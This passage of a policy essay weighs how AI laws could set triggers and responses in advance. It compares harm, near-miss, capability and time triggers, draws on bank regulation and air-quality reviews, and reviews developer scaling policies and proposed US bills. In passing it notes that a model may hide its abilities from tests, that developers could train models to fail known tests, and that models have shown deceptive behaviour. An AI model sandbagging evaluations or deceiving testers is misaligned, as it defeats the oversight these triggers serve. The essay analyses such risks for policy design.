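The mistake, if it was one, was also fairly easy to reverse. Users lost two models for 18 days, whereas OSHA's delays lasted years. Someone who thinks fast, hidden failures are likely might accept several such false alarms to stop one disaster. But frequent false alarms would make companies and courts less willing to cooperate. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government also needs milder remedies. For example, the government might have restricted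 Fable's hacking features while engineers studied the problem.

A hearing before the order would have protected Anthropic better, but it could have taken weeks, too long to stop a fast failure. Courts deal with the same problem by holding the hearing afterwards. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and in federal courts one issued without notice to the other side normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under a similar rule, officials would have had to defend the Fable order with evidence by 26 June. The judge would still have needed a standard for assessing that evidence, and lawmakers could have written one in advance.

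## Can the trigger and the response be settled in advance?

Lawmakers who write the standard before a dispute like the one over Fable 5 have to decide what evidence is enough, and what happens next, without knowing whose model the standard will affect. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes rules and promises of this kind, under which a developer holds back a model with a certain dangerous capability until certain protections are in place. A company can make the commitment voluntarily, or a regulator can impose it.

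People can agree on a trigger and a response in advance while disagreeing about the danger. Suppose one senator expects that within a year a model will be able to coach a novice through making a biological weapon, and another thinks no model ever will. Both could vote for a law requiring strict safeguards on any model that can do this. The first senator expects the safeguards to apply soon, and the second expects the law to cost little more than the testing.

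Karnofsky, who helped develop the approach and is married to Anthropic's president, concedes that tests will probably never fully rule out a dangerous capability. The approach may therefore not be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and close. It also suits a few distinct catastrophes better than harms that build up over many small incidents.

### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example | When it fires | How often it fires wrongly | How it can miss a danger |
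|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | An attack planned with the model kills people | After the damage | Rarely, though investigators may blame the wrong cause | It comes too late if the harm is irreversible |
| Near miss | Police foil a plot in which the model gave substantial help | Before serious harm, but usually after release | Sometimes, because many near misses would never have led to worse | The first failure may be the disaster |
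| Measured capability | Novices do much better in a test with the model than without it | Before release, if the test comes first | More often, because real attackers face obstacles the test leaves out | The model may hide its ability, or testers may fail to draw it out |
| Elapsed time | A year has passed since release | On a known date | Nearly always, if it imposes a ban on safe models | The danger may appear before the date |

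Triggers that fire earlier rest on weaker evidence, so they should lead to responses that are milder or easier to reverse. A date is a good reason to review the rules that apply to a model, but not to ban the model. A test result can justify extra safeguards, and a near miss can justify a temporary suspension while investigators find out what happened. A law could use all four triggers for the same model.

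### One trigger written out in full

A usable trigger needs more than a threshold. The example below adapts an experiment that Karnofsky describes, with invented numbers.

- **Measurement:** 200 volunteers with science degrees but no laboratory experience attempt harmless tasks that resemble the hardest steps in making a biological weapon. All of them can use the internet, and half can also use the model with its safeguards off.
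- **Who makes it:** A government testing institute runs the study. The developer pays but does not choose the staff.
- **Threshold:** At least five more people succeed in the group with the model than in the group without it.
- **Automatic action:** From the next day, the developer may offer the model only behind safeguards that an independent team has tried and failed to break. It may not publish the weights.
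- **Appeal:** The developer can go to a federal court, which must hear the case within 14 days. The restrictions apply in the meantime.
- **Expiry:** The restrictions lapse after a year unless the institute repeats the study and gets the same result.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but makes the study more likely to miss a dangerous model. Suppose 5% of the volunteers would succeed without the model. With a threshold of five, a model that makes no difference causes a false alarm about 7% of the time, and the study detects a model that raises the success rate to 15% about 90% of the time. With a threshold of ten, false alarms almost disappear, but the study misses the model that raises the success rate to 15% about 45% of the time.

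A study like this could take months. Anthropic (2026) supported a similar, extensive laboratory trial and found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. To allow for slow tests, Karnofsky proposes a buffer, with protections starting when quicker, easier tests suggest that the capability is near. In the example, a model that did well in a written biology exam would need the safeguards until the laboratory study cleared it. But Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the buffer would probably apply to nearly every frontier model.

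### Banks have had automatic triggers since 1991

Congress set triggers for intervening in banks after regulators had been too lenient with failing ones. In a 1991 audit, GAO found that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37 of 72 sampled cases. That year Congress passed a law requiring prompt corrective action, under which regulators take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) sets out the capital categories that trigger these steps. A bank's category depends on more than one ratio.

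| Category | Total capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% to 10% | Regulators can restrict deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Regulators can also make the bank dismiss managers |
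| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

The 2008 crisis was the first hard test. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories.

| Outcome by September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalised or on the official list of problem banks | 223 |
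| Dissolved with little or no loss to the deposit insurance fund | 46 |
| Open and off both lists | 30 |

All 270 failures cost the fund money, although the law's main purpose was to prevent such losses. The median loss was about 28% of a bank's assets, close to the 29% for the 25 banks that failed without meeting the trigger conditions. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that the process cut losses by one to three percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

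The trigger fired too late because capital falls only after other problems have developed. At the end of 2007, bad loans equalled 3.2% of assets at the banks that later failed and 1.0% at healthy ones. Most of the failed banks that GAO checked had been on a regulator's watch list, typically for 631 days before they closed. Yet nearly half of the banks that set off the trigger and failed had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. GAO had already called capital a lagging indicator in its 1991 audit.

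Regulators still valued the law. It gave state officials a procedure for closing a bank when they were under pressure to leave it open, and banks held extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. A count of failures doesn't show which banks survived because of that extra capital.

Regulators' own judgment was not a reliable substitute for preset triggers. They had the early warnings, but GAO found that in many cases they took no enforcement action or acted only in the final days. It recommended that they consider adding earlier triggers, such as one based on the quality of a bank's loans. Discretion remained a problem long afterwards. In *Bank Supervision* (2024), written after the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, GAO told the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer to fix weaknesses in how they escalate concerns.

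Like the capital ratio, an AI trigger based on deaths or damage would rarely be wrong but would often come too late. Test results and near misses are more like bad loans.

### Scheduled reviews and expiry dates

Even a well-chosen threshold can become outdated. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) examined 32 American initiatives for what they call planned adaptation, in which a programme commits in advance to reviewing a rule and organises the collection of new evidence for the review. Only five qualified. Six others were promises to review rules every few years, and the researchers could not confirm that any of those reviews had happened.

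Their best example is air pollution. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its health standards for major pollutants every five years. Outside scientists check the agency's summary of the evidence before policy officials decide whether to change a standard. The agency has missed deadlines, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued. But the reviews have led it to change many standards, tightening some and relaxing others. For soot and dust, it moved from measuring all airborne particles to measuring the smallest ones, after studies linked those most strongly to illness.

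Scheduled reviews also give people a reason to produce evidence. McCray and colleagues point out that few funders will pay to study a question that officials have closed. Before the particle reviews, Congress increased the research budget and scientists planned a ten-year programme around the main gaps in knowledge.

Agencies have understandable reasons to resist planned reviews of their rules. Companies are harder to hold to a rule that may soon change, reversing a rule looks weak, and reviews use money needed for new rules. In the prominent cases, pressure for planned adaptation came from outside the agency. An AI law would therefore need to make reviews compulsory and fund them. It would also need to require them much more often than every five years, because models may gain abilities within months.

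Under a sunset clause, a rule lapses if the review doesn't happen, whereas an air standard stays in force. A sunset clause can also end a limit on regulation. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a House discussion draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws on developing AI models. If Congress then did nothing, the states would get their powers back.

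One way to choose the default is by who can produce the missing evidence. In the biological weapons example, the government institute runs the study, so it makes sense for the restrictions to lapse if the institute does not repeat it. If only the developer had the necessary data, a lapse would reward it for withholding the data, so the restrictions should continue until the developer hands them over.

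### What developers did as their thresholds came near

AI companies have applied if-then commitments to themselves. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. In its policy, Anthropic committed to stricter safeguards at higher levels of capability, and to pausing if those safeguards were not ready.

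Anthropic kept the first important commitment in May 2025, when it switched on stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, including software that blocks dangerous questions and answers. It says it applied the safeguards even when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold.

In February 2026, before reaching the next levels, Anthropic rewrote the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company dropped its commitment to pause and turned some required protections into recommendations for the whole industry, but did not weaken protections already in place. Anthropic gave three reasons: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, the federal government had done little about AI safety, and one company might not be able to achieve some of the later safeguards alone. An executive told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing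 ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Anthropic's reasons may be sincere, and a pause by one company might achieve little if others carried on. Still, it dropped the commitment that might have stopped its work and kept the one it could more easily meet. Karnofsky had warned in 2024 that voluntary promises would not stop companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities in the long run, and had suggested escape clauses for cases where a less careful rival was catching up. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

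Anthropic may be close to one of its current thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model can reach it if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. METR's October study of the company suggested that AI might already be roughly doubling the speed of progress.

Under the July policy, Anthropic's plans at this threshold include keeping complete records of its AI development and publishing a risk report that outsiders review. The recommendations for the industry are far stricter. Under these, a developer should make a strong case that even a team backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting them alone, but it has made some commitments that apply if it is confident its rivals are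 meeting them too.

### Triggers in proposed US laws

A law could bind every American developer at once, which would remove part of the problem of rivals. The main proposals differ in what would trigger government action.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate plan | The government judges an advanced model unsafe | The government, though the company can challenge the decision in court | No published text in mid-September; reportedly on hold after that |
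| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Leaked on 16 October; Anthropic is rewriting part of it |
| House discussion draft | The developer's own thresholds for catastrophic risk | The developer, with fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety rules | Released for comment in June |
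| AI Kill Switch Act | A system capable of catastrophic harm | The Department of Homeland Security | Introduced in July |

The Senate plan comes from Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. It would also create a duty to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, Stan reports. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, cites sources who thought it was the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027. Newsquawk (2026) later relayed a Punchbowl report that the senators had been close to proposing a bill but that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold.

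Anthropic's draft has the most detailed trigger of the four. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part on state laws, not this test. Critics prefer the FRONTIER Act, which two House members from different parties introduced in July, partly because Anthropic's draft would make a dangerous model much harder to block.

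The word "imminent" in Anthropic's draft would make a capability-based trigger work almost like a harm-based one. Suppose the laboratory study in the earlier example showed that a model tripled novices' success rate. The Commerce Department would still have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, even if it knew of nobody planning an attack, and it might well lose. In June Anthropic had proposed a looser test, a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The study would be much more likely to meet that test.

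A strict test protects companies from arbitrary orders, and Anthropic had just faced an order it considered unjustified. But a law could protect companies in other ways, such as a quick appeal, without making the government wait until a disaster is close.

### Disputed results, gaming and standby powers

If a test result is ambiguous, the law has to specify whether the developer or the government prevails. Anthropic's draft would favour the developer, because the government has to prove its case. A law could instead require temporary safeguards until better evidence arrives, as Anthropic says it did with its own models. That seems right when the safeguards impose little burden, but less so when it means withdrawing a model that millions of people use.

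Companies can also game a trigger. A bank can delay admitting that its loans have gone bad, and an AI developer can train a model to do badly on a known test. But a developer that stays below a threshold by removing dangerous biology from its training data is doing what the law is meant to encourage. Secret test questions and evaluators the developer didn't choose help to distinguish a safer model from one trained to do badly on the test. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would certify themselves and developers could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects these evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

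Critics of regulation fear that thresholds will only get stricter, because officials get blamed for disasters but not for useful products that never appear. Air standards show that this isn't inevitable, and Anthropic's commitments became looser. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains instead that thresholds loosen. Someone writing a commitment in 2020 might have promised to pause if AI showed deceptive behaviour. Models have since done so or come close, and nobody paused. Perhaps people learned that this was a poor trigger, or perhaps they changed the threshold because stopping had become expensive. A written record of why each threshold changed would make it easier to tell which.

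The government's reserve powers are open to abuse, particularly if no trigger limits them. When the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 in June, it did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026). The public therefore saw a restriction on one company with no published measurement, threshold or expiry date. A trigger written in advance would have limited officials as well as the company, because officials would have had to point to a test result.

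But lawmakers cannot write a trigger for a danger nobody has foreseen. Anthropic's draft would bar every other agency from suspending a model and, as reported, covers only three sources of risk. If a flaw in a popular model made hospital software recommend fatal doses, the draft would give the government no way to suspend the model, however strong the evidence. A reserve power that expires within days unless a judge extends it would cover such a case, and would be harder to abuse than the power the government used in June.
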